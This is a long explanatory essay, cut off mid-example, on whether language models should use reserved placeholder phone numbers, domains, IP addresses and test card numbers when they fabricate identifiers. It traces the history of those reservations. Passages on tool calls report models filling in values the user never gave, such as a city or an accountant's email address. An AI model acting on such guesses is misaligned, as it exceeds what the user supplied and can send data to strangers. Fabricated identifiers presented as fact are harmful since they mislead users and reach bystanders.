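# Should language models use reserved placeholder identifiers when they invent details?

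## What it means for a language model to invent an identifier

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce text full of identifiers. An identifier is a string that points to one particular person, place, account, machine or other thing, such as a phone number, an email address, a web domain, a card number or the name of a software package. A summary with one badly chosen adjective is still usable, but a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else or to nobody. Models often write identifiers that have the correct format but no basis in fact. Telephone and internet authorities have set aside certain numbers and names for fiction, documentation and testing, and the companies that train models face the question of whether a model should use one of these when it would otherwise make up an identifier.

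Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the phone number of a small hardware shop in Leeds. The number isn't in the conversation, no web search has supplied it, and the model didn't retain it from training. The model replies with eleven digits in the usual British format, beginning with the Leeds area code, 0113, and nothing in the reply marks the number as a guess.

### How the digits get there

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In the Leeds case, the text so far includes a question about a phone number and perhaps the start of an answer, "You can reach them on". Digits nearly always follow wording like that, so the model gives them nearly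 all the probability. The prompt mentions Leeds, and Leeds numbers in the training data begin with 0113, so 0113 is by far the most likely way for the number to start.

Then the pattern runs out, because the remaining seven digits depend only on what a phone company happened to assign. If the model has no link between this shop and a number, its probabilities for the next digit are spread over many candidates, roughly according to how often each appears at that place in similar numbers. The software still picks one, and that digit becomes part of the text and influences the next. After the seventh digit, the model again has a strong pattern to follow, because Leeds numbers end there. Nothing compares the string with a directory at any step. The printed number doesn't show how probable each digit was, so a digit chosen with a probability of 12 percent looks the same as one chosen with 99 percent.

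A language model learns an identifier's format more easily than its value because the format follows a rule. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, separated systematic facts from arbitrary ones, and most identifiers mix the two. In a phone number, the area code is systematic and the rest is arbitrary. Web domains and email addresses are more systematic, since a firm's domain is often its name, so a guess at one is sometimes correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses photographs of pets as a comparison. A program can learn to sort the photographs into cats and dogs, but no number of examples would teach it to work out an animal's birthday from its picture.

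Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into mathematics. They began by treating a language model as a judge of statements: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then proved that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, less some correction terms. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the judge must often fail, and so the writer must too. For arbitrary facts they derived a more specific bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

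err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and sr is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once. |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text) keeps it small. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many others never appeared.

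A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so the second term lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. A phone number with seven free digits has nearly ten million, so the term is almost zero. Phone numbers therefore fit the theorem rather better than the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues used to illustrate it. They add that large models seldom err on facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. By the same reasoning, a model should usually get a national bank's helpline number right, but not the hardware shop's number.

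Kalai and colleagues' argument about why models invent details covers any system fitted to the distribution of human text. They therefore reject the explanation that writing one token at a time is the cause, since people also speak one word at a time. As a small demonstration, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, to give Kalai's birthday in the form DD-MM, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are valid dates, but they are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

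In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that models learned the format of a fact before its value. They trained small models on synthetic biographies that gave each person a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. No detail could be inferred from any other, so a model had to memorize each person's details to get them right. Very early in training, the models learned which values occur and how often, and they performed exactly as well as an ideal predictor with no information about any individual. Their progress then stopped for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. After that, the models began to associate particular values with particular names.

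This is partly due to attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier word gets in a prediction. In the early phase, the models put little weight on the person's name, probably because they were relying on the words that show what type of detail comes next. Those words are enough to determine the detail's format, but its value depends on the name. The circuits that connect the name to the value formed during the plateau.

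Less expectedly, as soon as the models in the experiment began to recall correct values for people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong values for people who were not in it, though with less confidence than for people in the data. The models had only 44 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and no biography contained a phone number. But a phone number is much like the birth dates in those biographies, because its format appears in countless documents and its value in perhaps two or three.

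A model doesn't have to invent the eleven digits. It can abstain by saying that it doesn't know the detail. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies only to models whose probabilities match real frequencies, as they tend to after pretraining, and a model that abstained whenever it was unsure would not be subject to it. Later training could teach a model to do this, but the usual tests discourage it because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under such scoring, even a guess with a one in ten million chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers can still considerably change how a model responds when it doesn't know something. OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 percent of the questions and got 75 percent wrong,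 while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, with almost the same share of right answers.

### Recalled, misattributed and fabricated values

When a model supplies an identifier in answer to a factual question, the value can have one of three origins. It may be a correct recall, as when the model gives the right number for the bank's helpline because hundreds of web pages printed it. It may be a misattributed identifier, a real one that the model attached to the wrong person or business. For example, a caller who wants the hardware shop gets a plumber two streets away, whose number appeared next to the shop's name in some directory. Or it may be a fabricated identifier, like the Leeds number, which the model composed with no source in the prompt, a tool result or a remembered fact.

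"Fabricated" describes where a string came from, so a fabricated string can still be correct. A model that writes "info" in front of a firm's domain has invented an email address that may well work. Recalled values can also be out of date. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes a chatbot giving out the journalist's own old address and phone number, and whoever has that number today may get the calls.

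A bystander is someone outside the conversation who is contacted, exposed or billed because of an identifier the model gave. A misattributed number leads to a bystander almost by definition, but a fabricated number does so only if there is a collision, meaning that somebody happens to be using that number.

A rule about placeholders could prevent only one of the two kinds of error. A model that is composing digits could use harmless ones instead, but a model that has tied the plumber's number to the hardware shop has a source for the number, so a rule about missing sources would not stop it. An outside observer can't always tell which error has occurred. Elia reported in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (2026) that Gemini and ChatGPT gave a Spanish engineer's private mobile number as the contact for several unrelated businesses. One expert suspected that the models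 had retrieved it from pages linking the number to a business, while another suspected that they had generated it with no record behind it.

### Stories, answers and tool calls

Whether a made-up identifier is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Someone who wants a short story, a sample invoice or fifty rows of dummy customers is asking for openly invented material. A phone number on a fictional detective's business card can't be wrong, because there is no true value for the model to look up, but it could still belong to a real person.

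In a factual answer, a true value exists, or the user assumes it does, and the user means to act on it. The request for the hardware shop's number calls for this kind of answer.

The remaining situation is a tool call with a missing value. A tool call is a request that a model sends to a program, with named values to fill in. Anthropic's developer guide, *Tool use with Claude*, gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location and a user who asks only "What's the weather?". The model may fill in "New York, NY", which the user never mentioned. According to Anthropic, its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice the gap and ask. A forecast for the wrong city does little harm. But if the user asks a model to email an invoice to "our accountant" and gives no address, a similar guess may send the invoice to a stranger before anyone has read the address.

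Guesses of this kind are common among smaller models. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) gave nine models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, 174 requests for biomedical software that left out a required value. The models invented the value in up to 62.1 percent of the requests, and even the most accurate setting did so in 27.6 percent. All nine ran on a single graphics card, and most of the invented values across the study were file paths and analysis settings, so the rates do not carry over to phone numbers or to the largest models. Tzanis and Klontzas's own system leaves the missing value empty, shows the user the value's name and description, and waits.

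### The proposal and its rivals

A reserved identifier is one that the body running a numbering or naming system has set aside for fiction, documentation or testing, so it should not reach anyone. Familiar examples are certain blocks of phone numbers and the domain example.com. The proposal is to train models to write a reserved identifier whenever they are about to write an identifier of that kind and have no source for it in the prompt, a tool result or a remembered fact, unless the user or developer has asked for something else.

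Under the rule, an invented phone number comes from the reserved range of the relevant country, and an invented email address uses a reserved domain. Identifiers that have a source stay unchanged, and where no suitable reserved values exist, the model has to do something else. The rule also needs a trigger that makes the model use a placeholder or abstain instead of giving a value. In a request for a sample invoice, the wording can be the trigger. For the hardware shop, the trigger has to be some sign that the model has no number to recall, which is much harder to obtain.

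The proposal concerns a default. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, defines defaults as starting points that apply when the user or developer has stated no preference. Hard rules apply whatever anyone asks. A novelist who wanted an ordinary-looking Leeds phone number could therefore still have one. OpenAI also distinguishes defaults that context alone can shift, such as tone, from those that only an explicit instruction can override, such as truthfulness. If context is enough, a request for "realistic test data" might switch reserved values off without anyone considering bystanders, whereas if an explicit instruction is required, the same request gets reserved numbers until the user objects to them.

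People who favour reserved values think that a model filling a gap should use a value that reaches nobody. Others think it should look the detail up or leave it out. Leaving it out includes asking the user, abstaining, or writing a visible blank, which is a marked gap such as [PHONE NUMBER] that no reader or program can mistake for a real value. Still others want realistic details, because obvious dummy values make a story, a mock-up or a test file less effective.

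A rule close to "look it up or leave it out" is already in use. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), a blog post about the standing instructions that developers give to coding assistants, reproduces one from Anthropic's Claude Code: "You must NEVER generate or guess URLs for the user". The rule makes an exception when the model is confident that the URLs will help with programming. So even this strictly worded rule depends on what the user is doing with the address. Someone could likewise consistently want a model to make up a realistic number for a novel, search the web for the hardware shop, and ask the user a question before the invoice goes out.

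## Where reserved phone numbers, domains and card numbers came from

Telephone regulators and internet engineers set aside most of today's reserved identifiers for human writers, long before chatbots existed. Screenwriters made up phone numbers for their characters, programmers made up web addresses for their manuals, and some of these turned out to belong to somebody. The remedies differ mainly in what happens when someone uses the reserved value. A caller to a reserved British phone number hears a recorded voice, while a visitor to example.com gets a working web page.

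### The 555 exchange

A phone number in the North American Numbering Plan, which includes the United States and Canada, has a three-digit area code, a three-digit exchange and a four-digit line number, so each area code has room for 10,000 numbers in the 555 exchange. According to computer.rip (2021), a blog on the history of technology, phone companies seem to have kept this exchange for their own special purposes from the beginning of the plan, and ordinary subscribers did not get 555 numbers. In the early 1960s the companies began offering directory assistance, the service that looks up numbers for callers, at 555-1212 in nearly every area code. Almost nothing else they tried in the exchange succeeded, so it stayed mostly empty, which made it convenient for fictional numbers in film and television.

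Callers used to give a phone exchange as a word whose first two letters stood for digits on the dial, so "KLondike 5" meant 555. According to the encyclopedia article *555 (telephone number)*, scriptwriters sometimes invented exchanges such as QUincy and ZEbra, which nobody could call because old dials had no Q or Z. By the article's account, phone companies began encouraging scriptwriters to use 555 in the 1960s. Its early examples are 555-3485 in *The Second Time Around* (1961) and 555-2106 in *Panic in Year Zero!* (1962). By 1993 the practice was familiar enough for a joke in *Last Action Hero*, in which a boy points to the 555 numbers as proof that he is inside a film.

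All this was custom, and no rule kept the numbers out of service. In November 1992 the plan's administrator, NANPA, proposed putting the empty exchange to commercial use. It did so because few seven-digit numbers remained that could work the same way across the continent, and companies selling information by phone wanted them, according to ATIS's *555 NXX Line Number Reference Document* (2017), a history by the industry association whose committee writes the numbering rules. A taxi firm, for instance, could in theory have advertised 555-TAXI everywhere and had each call connected to a local car service.

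The committee adopted its rules for the exchange in April 1994. At the same time, the industry reserved 100 numbers, 555-0100 through 555-0199, as "fictitious, non-working numbers" for entertainment and advertising. Under the committee's plan, NANPA was to notify the Motion Picture Association and a screenwriters' guild, among others.

This left fiction writers with one percent of the 555 exchange they had been borrowing. Some of the other numbers had never been safe to use in fiction. ATIS's list of services that already existed in June 1994 shows 555-1234, which many people would choose as an obvious fake, in use in two area codes, and another service using 555-1000 in seven.

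NANPA began taking applications on June 17, 1994, with a limit of five numbers per applicant. By August 2000 it had assigned about 7,000 of the 10,000 numbers, and it cut the limit to one. Hardly any of the numbers ever worked. The rules required each holder to arrange call routing and billing with phone companies, most of which were reluctant to cooperate. By January 2015 NANPA had received notices of service for fewer than 100 numbers, the latest from March 2002. When its staff followed up on those notices, they found that one holder had died, and another admitted that the number was not in service but wanted to keep it.

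NANPA recovered nearly 8,000 numbers in 2015 and 2016, and the committee withdrew its rules for assigning them. By October 31, 2016, 9,898 of the 10,000 numbers had no holder. The other 102 were the hundred numbers reserved for fiction, the directory assistance number, and 555-4334, the only number a holder had certified as in service. NANPA's *555 Line Numbers* still lists these exceptions. Canada kept the same hundred numbers for film and television, according to *555 Line Numbers*, a page by the Canadian administrator, CNAC.

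A 555 number from an old film is therefore not a reserved identifier unless the next two digits are 01. *Ghostbusters* and *The Rockford Files* both used 555-2368, which probably reaches nobody today, but the committee could reopen the exchange. A model that learned from film scripts to put any four digits after 555 would be following a custom that ended in 1994. The reservation also does not cover toll-free numbers. A toll-free 555 number in the 2013 video game *The Last of Us* turned out to belong to a phone-sex line.

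### Songs, films and a cartoon

The other well-known accidents involved numbers with no protection. Tommy Tutone's song "867-5309/Jenny" came out in 1981. More than thirty years later, Stokel-Walker reported in *The 20,000 fake phone numbers* that many Americans with those digits in their phone number still got prank calls every day. The title gives no area code, and the same seven digits can exist in every area code, so callers reached subscribers all over the country.

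The comedy *Bruce Almighty* repeated the mistake. In cinemas the film showed 776-2323 as the number for calling God, and people with that number in several area codes began to receive calls. The video release uses 555-0123, which is in the reserved range. Earlier, subscribers who had never heard of Wilson Pickett's 1966 song "634-5789" had to change their numbers because of it. The Time's "777-9311" used the musician Dez Dickerson's own number, and he received calls until he changed it.

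Even a 555 number could cause harm outside North America. In 1994 Gary Larson's cartoon *The Far Side* showed graffiti with a 555 number for prank calls to Satan. 555 was then an ordinary exchange in Australia. The Australian who had the number was harassed and unsuccessfully sued Larson and the cartoon's syndicate for defamation.

The South Korean series *Squid Game* showed a real phone number, and its owner got about 4,000 calls a day. The producers had to edit the episode to change the number. Samantha Yorke, a member of Australia's communications regulator, described the case, the only one here with a figure, in a radio interview that ACMA (2026) published.

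In these cases a very large audience saw or heard one number. A chatbot that fabricates a number usually gives it to one person, who might call it once or twice, so the 4,000 calls are a poor guide to how many calls a single fabricated number would cause. The incidents do show that people dial numbers they know to be fictional, and users who ask a chatbot for a shop's number have a much better reason to dial the one they get.

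### Regulators in Britain, Australia and Ireland

Britain's reserved numbers date from a national renumbering on April 22, 2000, which freed capacity on the network. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, reserves 20 ranges, each of 1,000 numbers, for television and radio drama. Fifteen of them belong to particular places, including London, Cardiff and Leeds. Four cover mobile, freephone, premium-rate and UK-wide numbers. The last uses 01632, a dialling code not assigned to any place, which Ofcom suggests for towns without their own range. Ofcom did not reserve numbers under every area code because it also has to keep enough for real subscribers.

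The Leeds range runs from 0113 496 0000 to 0113 496 0999. A model that generated the seven digits of the hardware shop's number at random would land in this range once in 10,000 tries, so it would have to use the range deliberately to follow the proposal.

Ofcom does not allocate these numbers to phone companies, because customers who received one might be flooded with calls after a broadcast. Stokel-Walker tried 07700 900461, the Doctor's number in a 2008 episode of *Doctor Who*, and heard an automated message saying the number was not recognised. The drama numbers are also on a list, described in Ofcom's *Telecoms numbering*, that phone companies can use to identify and block incoming calls that show an invalid caller number.

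An Ofcom official told Stokel-Walker that there were so many ranges to make the numbers realistic. A series set in Manchester, such as *Coronation Street*, can show a number that begins with 0161, as viewers would expect. Unlike 555 numbers, British drama numbers therefore do not look fictional. That suits a television audience, but someone who asked a chatbot for the hardware shop's number could not tell, before dialling, that 0113 496 0123 was a placeholder.

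The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), warns in *Choose your phone number* that people often call real numbers that appear in fiction. ACMA's *Phone numbers for use in TV shows, films and creative works* lists the landline numbers reserved for this use. Each has one of the four regional codes (02, 03, 07 or 08), then 5550 or 7010, then any four digits, which gives 80,000 numbers. Writers can use them for free and without permission.

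ACMA offers far fewer mobile numbers, with only 30 scattered between 0491 570 006 and 0491 579 760. It also offers 11 freephone and local-rate numbers. Yorke said in the interview that Australians already use 86 million of the 100 million mobile numbers that begin with 04, which may be one reason the mobile list is short.

The 30 Australian mobile numbers are scattered and follow no rule like "0113 496 0 and any three digits", so a model that remembers only their general format could easily produce a number that is not on the list.

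Ireland already had a prefix for drama, 020, but Irish mobile numbers all begin with 08, and film companies asked for numbers that could pass as mobile numbers. In a 2021 consultation, *Review of the Numbering Conditions of Use*, the Irish regulator ComReg proposed the thousand numbers from 089 011 0000 to 089 011 0999. It chose 089 because viewers would take it for a genuine mobile prefix and would not connect it with any one phone company. ComReg assigns drama numbers to no operator, so they are inactive and a viewer who calls one cannot reach a subscriber.

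All six phone companies that replied agreed. According to ComReg's *Response to Consultation 21/28*, one of them, Three, pointed out that reserving 1,000 mobile numbers would probably take a whole block of 100,000 out of use, because networks direct mobile calls by blocks of that size. ComReg noted the point and adopted the range, effective July 19, 2021. Both Irish ranges are still in ComReg's 2026 *Draft Numbering Conditions of Use and Application Process*.

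### Domain names

Domains needed a different solution because both people and programs use them. When a program opens example.com, it must first turn the name into a numerical address. It passes the name to a software library on the same computer, which queries a caching server that stores recent answers. If the caching server has no answer, it queries an authoritative server, which holds the official record. These components make up the Domain Name System, or DNS.

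*Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) set aside four top-level domains, which are endings like .com. It is usually called RFC 2606, after its number in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) series of technical standards and advice. It recommends .test for trying out DNS software, .example for documentation, and .invalid for names that should obviously not work. Computers already used the fourth, .localhost, to refer to themselves. It also records that the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the internet's central registries, had reserved example.com, example.net and example.org.

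Eastlake and Panitz had two kinds of accident in mind. In one, an organisation makes up a top-level domain for tests on its own network, and the same domain later comes into real use. People on that network who try to reach the real sites then get the test machines instead. In the other, a programmer writes code that contacts a made-up name, expecting the code to stay in the laboratory, and it ends up running on the public internet. This can also happen when a reader copies an example from a manual into a working program. Eastlake and Panitz added that somebody might later acquire legal rights in a name that a manual had used as an example.

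The same thing happens with a language model's output as with their manual. A user asks for sample code, the model fills in a domain, and the user runs the code without changing the domain. If the model made up the domain, the program contacts whoever owns it or later registers it.

Eastlake and Panitz did not specify what software should do with the reserved names. Cheshire and Krochmal (2013), in *Special-Use Domain Names*, known as RFC 6761, supplied the missing instructions. They went through every participant in a lookup, from the user to the registry that sells names, and stated what each should do. The results differ a good deal:

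- For a name ending in .invalid, the library should return a failure at once without asking any server. If the question reaches a caching server anyway, the server should answer NXDOMAIN, the DNS code for a name that does not exist.
- For .test, servers should also return a failure by default, but an administrator can make such names work on a private network. The same .test name may therefore reach a machine in one company and nothing in another.
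- A name ending in .localhost should always lead back to the user's own computer.
- Names under .example, example.com, example.net and example.org get no special treatment from software. The lookup proceeds as it would for any other name.

Cheshire and Krochmal argued for writing such behaviour into the protocol. If a registry merely promised never to sell a certain name, strangers would be protected from receiving traffic sent to it, but software still couldn't count on a lookup failing, because a company can configure its own DNS servers to answer as it likes. A program that relied on the name's absence could fail on that company's network, and its developer would have nobody to complain to. If the protocol itself requires the lookup to fail, a server that gives any other answer is breaking the rules, even on a private network.

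Nobody can register example.com or have it transferred, as IANA's *Example Domains* explains, but it leads to a real website, which IANA runs to tell visitors what the name is for. Cheshire and Krochmal were amused that the website at www.example.org announces that nobody can register the name. The domain is safe for bystanders because IANA owns the server it leads to.

Email to these domains used to fail slowly. *Fewer bad examples for mail* (2019), a post on John Levine's blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, describes what happened to a message sent to jon@example.org. The sender's mail server looked for an MX record, the DNS entry that names a domain's mail server, and found none. It then tried the domain's ordinary address, which belongs to a web server, and timed out after a minute or two. Mail software treats a timeout as a temporary problem, so it kept retrying, in some cases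 for a week, before telling the sender that delivery had failed.

In 2015 the IETF published the "null MX" record, a standard way to declare that a domain accepts no mail. IANA had added it to the example domains by November 2019, so mail to them now fails immediately. If a model had to send an invoice to "our accountant" and wrote accountant@example.com, no stranger would receive the invoice, and an error would come back at once. Before that change, the user might have believed for days that the accountant had it.

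IANA also restricted the websites. According to its *Changes to HTTP service for example domains* (2024), since September 2024 they have rejected POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests, which programs use to submit or change data, with error 405, "Method Not Allowed". IANA acknowledged that programs sometimes contact the domains because somebody copied a configuration from sample documentation. It warned developers not to use the sites for testing and reserved the right to change them without notice. Style guides such as MongoDB's *URLs and Domain Names* still require these domains in documentation, where nothing is meant to connect to them.

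### Network addresses

Domain names stand for numerical addresses, which computers use to send data to each other. In IPv4, the older of the two systems in use, an address consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 192.0.2.10. *IPv4 Examples*, or RFC 5737 (Arkko et al., 2010), lists three blocks for documentation: 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24 and 203.0.113.0/24. The "/24" means that the first 24 of an address's 32 binary digits are fixed. The other eight can vary, so each block has 256 addresses, for a total of 768.

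Arkko et al. recommend that network operators add the documentation blocks to their lists of addresses that cannot be routed, and to their packet filters if they use any. A packet, the small unit in which data crosses the internet, should then get no further than the first network that follows the advice. No machine is supposed to use these addresses, whereas IANA runs one at example.com, and homes and offices give private addresses to working machines on their local networks. Arkko et al. state that the documentation blocks are not for local use and that operators can filter them on private networks too.

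IPv6, the newer system, has addresses of 128 binary digits, usually written in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. RFC 3849, dated July 2004, reserved the first IPv6 range for documentation, 2001:db8::/32, in which every address begins with 2001:db8. In 2024 RFC 9637 added a second range, 3fff::/20, which is 4,096 times as large, because authors describing the address plan of a very large network needed more room for realistic examples.

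Irish film companies asked for a reserved range of mobile numbers for the same reason. People are more likely to keep to reserved values that suit what they are writing, so the authorities have repeatedly added ranges. The table lists the values, with the year of the reservation or of the document that records it.

| System | Reserved values | Authority | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American phone numbers | 555-0100 to 555-0199 in ordinary area codes | ATIS's numbering committee and NANPA | 1994 |
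| British phone numbers | 20 ranges of 1,000, such as 0113 496 0000 to 0999 (Leeds) and 07700 900000 to 900999 (mobile) | Ofcom | After April 2000 |
| Australian phone numbers | 02, 03, 07 or 08, then 5550 xxxx or 7010 xxxx; 30 listed mobile numbers; 11 freephone and local-rate numbers | ACMA | In use by 2026 |
| Irish phone numbers | 020 and any seven digits; 089 011 0000 to 0999 | ComReg | 020 before 2021; 089 range in 2021 |
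| Domain names | .test, .example, .invalid, .localhost; example.com, example.net, example.org | IETF and IANA | 1999 |
| IPv4 addresses | All addresses that begin with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 or 203.0.113 | IETF | 2010 |
| IPv6 addresses | 2001:db8::/32; 3fff::/20 | IETF | 2004; 2024 |

### Payment cards

The table omits payment cards because their test numbers come from payment companies rather than a regulator or standards body. Developers building an online shop need to test the checkout page without charging anybody, so companies such as Stripe, which processes payments for websites, publish card numbers for that purpose. One widely used Mastercard test number is 5555 5555 5555 4444.

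The number has to look valid to software. Many checkout pages test a card number before they contact a bank, using a piece of arithmetic that the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn devised in the 1950s. The Luhn check works like this:

1. Start at the right-hand end and double every second digit, beginning with the second from the right.
2. Where doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, both the changed ones and the unchanged ones. The card number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

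In 5555 5555 5555 4444, the digits to double are six of the fives and two of the fours. Each five becomes 10 and then, after the subtraction, 1. Each four becomes 8. The doubled digits contribute 6 × 1 + 2 × 8 = 22. The other six fives and two fours stay as they are and contribute 6 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 38. The total is 60, so the number passes.

If a customer types the last digit as 5 instead of 4, the total becomes 61 and the number fails. The check catches every single-digit error because, in any given position, each of the ten digits adds a different amount to the total. This is true even in the doubled positions, where doubling and subtracting turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The check also catches swapped neighbouring digits, unless they are 0 and 9.

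For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit makes the total a multiple of 10. A model that made up sixteen digits while ignoring the rule would therefore produce a passing number about one time in ten. A number can pass even if no bank has issued it, because the check tests only for errors in the digits. Phone numbers have no check digit, so a program could not detect a mistake in a fabricated phone number from the digits alone before somebody dials it.

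In Stripe's test mode, charging the card number 5555 5555 5555 4444 produces a simulated payment, but the same charge fails on the live service. Other test numbers simulate a refusal, so that developers can see how their shop handles a customer with too little money. Software can identify these numbers only by comparing them with a list, because nothing in the sixteen digits marks them as test values.

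## The case for making reserved identifiers the default

Style guides already set the rule for technical writers that is proposed here for language models. Google's *Format phone numbers in text*, in its developer documentation style guide, tells writers to take example numbers from a reserved range and adds, "Never use a real phone number in examples." Splunk's *Phone numbers* has almost the same sentence and offers a fictitious Australian number to writers who need a foreign one. Google's *Example domains and names* extends the rule to domains, email addresses, network addresses and street addresses, for which it supplies the imaginary 1800 Amphibious Blvd. DigitalOcean's *Domains and IP Ranges* also forbids writers to make example domains clickable.

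These rules exist because readers copy examples. Vonage's *Phone Numbers* (2021) warns that the owner of a number in sample code could get strange calls from developers who copied and ran the code. On the blog of Cloud Foundry, an open-source software project, a contributor admits never having considered that an example address could do harm by leading to a real network. The contributor worries that readers could get into trouble by running a command such as nmap, which probes a network for open connections, on such an address.

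The guides contain mistakes. Google's range of example phone numbers begins with 800, a toll-free code, but the United States reserves example numbers only in ordinary area codes. IETF's *Example addresses*, a guide for people who write internet standards, gives a formula for British numbers in which any area code is followed by 496 and then four digits from 0000 to 0999, but Ofcom reserved local ranges for only fifteen places. A model that learned the practice from such guides would sometimes write a number that isn't reserved, so a developer would have to train it on the regulators' own lists.

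Nobody appears to have proposed reserved identifiers as a trained default for language models. The nearest published rule is *Use Cliche Data in Documentation* (Haugabook, 2026), an instruction file for coding assistants that requires example.com and similar values in any documentation they write. The file is meant to stop the assistant from copying a client's real details into a public manual, so it covers values that have a source rather than the invented ones this proposal concerns. It also works only in projects whose developers add it, and its approved phone number, (555) 123-4567, is not in the reserved range.

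The case for a trained default therefore rests on documentation practice, and runs as follows:

1. Some requests need an identifier in a particular place, and neither the user nor a tool has supplied one.
2. A realistic identifier that the model makes up may belong to somebody, now or later.
3. A reserved identifier should reach nobody.
4. Where the detail is openly invented, a reserved identifier serves the user about as well as a realistic one.
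5. For openly invented details, a reserved identifier is therefore the better default.

### Do the premises hold?

Test data is the clearest case where a model needs to invent details instead of leaving them blank. A programmer who asks for fifty dummy customers wants fifty phone numbers, because a column of blanks would not show whether the software stores and displays phone numbers correctly. The need is less clear for a sample invoice, since many users would be content with [PHONE NUMBER] at the top.

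Software also creates slots when it requires a model to fill in a form with fixed fields. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed thirteen models a social-media post with 12,400 likes but none of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 percent of trials when it answered in prose. When the form had a required field for the public's mood, it did so in all 40 trials, and nine other models did the same. Usman tested opinions and quotations rather than contact details, but a required phone field puts a model in the same position.

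Usman recommends adding an "insufficient evidence" option to the form so that a model doesn't have to invent an answer. GPT-5.5 chose that option every time, but the nine models with freely available weights still invented an answer in 60 to 100 percent of trials. If models like these also invent phone numbers when they could decline to answer, reserved numbers would at least prevent calls to strangers.

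A made-up identifier may belong to someone, and the more often this happens, the stronger the case for reserved identifiers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) provides some early evidence. It reports that 100,000 replies from a DeepMind chatbot contained 2,790 different phone numbers, of which 479 were in the training data, including some people's real mobile numbers. The model may have been repeating those 479, so the proposed default is aimed at numbers like the other 2,311, which it had probably made up.

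If a model invents a domain that nobody owns, an attacker can register it later and use it to cause harm. Reserved domains such as example.com prevent this because nobody can register them. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected web addresses that two language models invented for well-known brands and tracked who registered them. Attackers registered some of the domains 18 to 51 days after the team had predicted their use. Software developers face a similar risk. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) found invented domains and GitHub accounts in code from four models, and warned that an attacker could claim many such names and wait for users to connect.

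A developer could instead check that each made-up identifier is not already in use, but such checks have limits. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a collection of synthetic people for testing AI agents, screened its profiles for resemblance to well-known people but not to anyone else, because no comprehensive register of ordinary people exists and building one would create privacy risks. It gave the profiles reserved email domains, but for the phone numbers it could only warn users not to contact anyone with them.

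Reserved values have occasionally reached someone. *Microsoft mishandling example.com* reports that, from February 2020, Microsoft's automatic set-up service for Outlook directed accounts at example.com to the mail servers of Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese manufacturer. Anyone who tried out Outlook with a dummy account may have sent its password there. The public records for example.com were correct, and the mistake was in Microsoft's database. TechRadar's *Microsoft has finally fixed a bizarre issue that saw it reroute traffic* reports that the company has since corrected it. The incident is a reason to write that reserved values "should reach nobody" rather than "cannot", but it hardly favours realistic addresses, which can reach a stranger without any database error.

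How much the user loses depends on the purpose. A detective's business card in a novel is just as convincing with a number from Ofcom's Leeds range, because the range looks ordinary. An address at example.com is more conspicuous, so Google bought domains that look like company names, such as altostrat.com and cymbalgroup.com, and keeps them for its own writers to use in documentation. An AI developer could do the same for its models.

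Reserved identifiers don't suit some research. *PrivacyLens* (2024) tests whether models respect privacy when they act for a user, and its instructions to the model that simulates emails and other data forbid placeholders, because the material has to look real. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) describes a dataset that avoids relying on predictable addresses like john.smith@example.com, which can distort measurements of how much a model memorises. Random letters before the @ might solve most of that problem while keeping the reserved domain. In both cases, the researchers knew what they needed and could override the default by asking for it.

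For openly invented details, the argument supports using reserved identifiers over realistic fakes, but not over visible blanks where a blank would do. Google's guide accepts either, so writers can put EMAIL_ADDRESS where an address would go.

### Finding placeholders in a draft

Reserved identifiers have a second benefit, which is that a program can find them. Suppose a landlord in San Francisco asks a chatbot for a letter telling tenants whom to contact about repairs, and gives no contact details. The model writes 415-555-0142 and repairs@example.com. Before the letter goes out, a small program checks it:

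1. It finds every string that looks like a phone number and removes the spaces, hyphens and brackets, along with any +1 at the front. The number becomes 4155550142.
2. It compares the ten digits with a pattern: any three digits, then 55501, then any two digits. The number matches.
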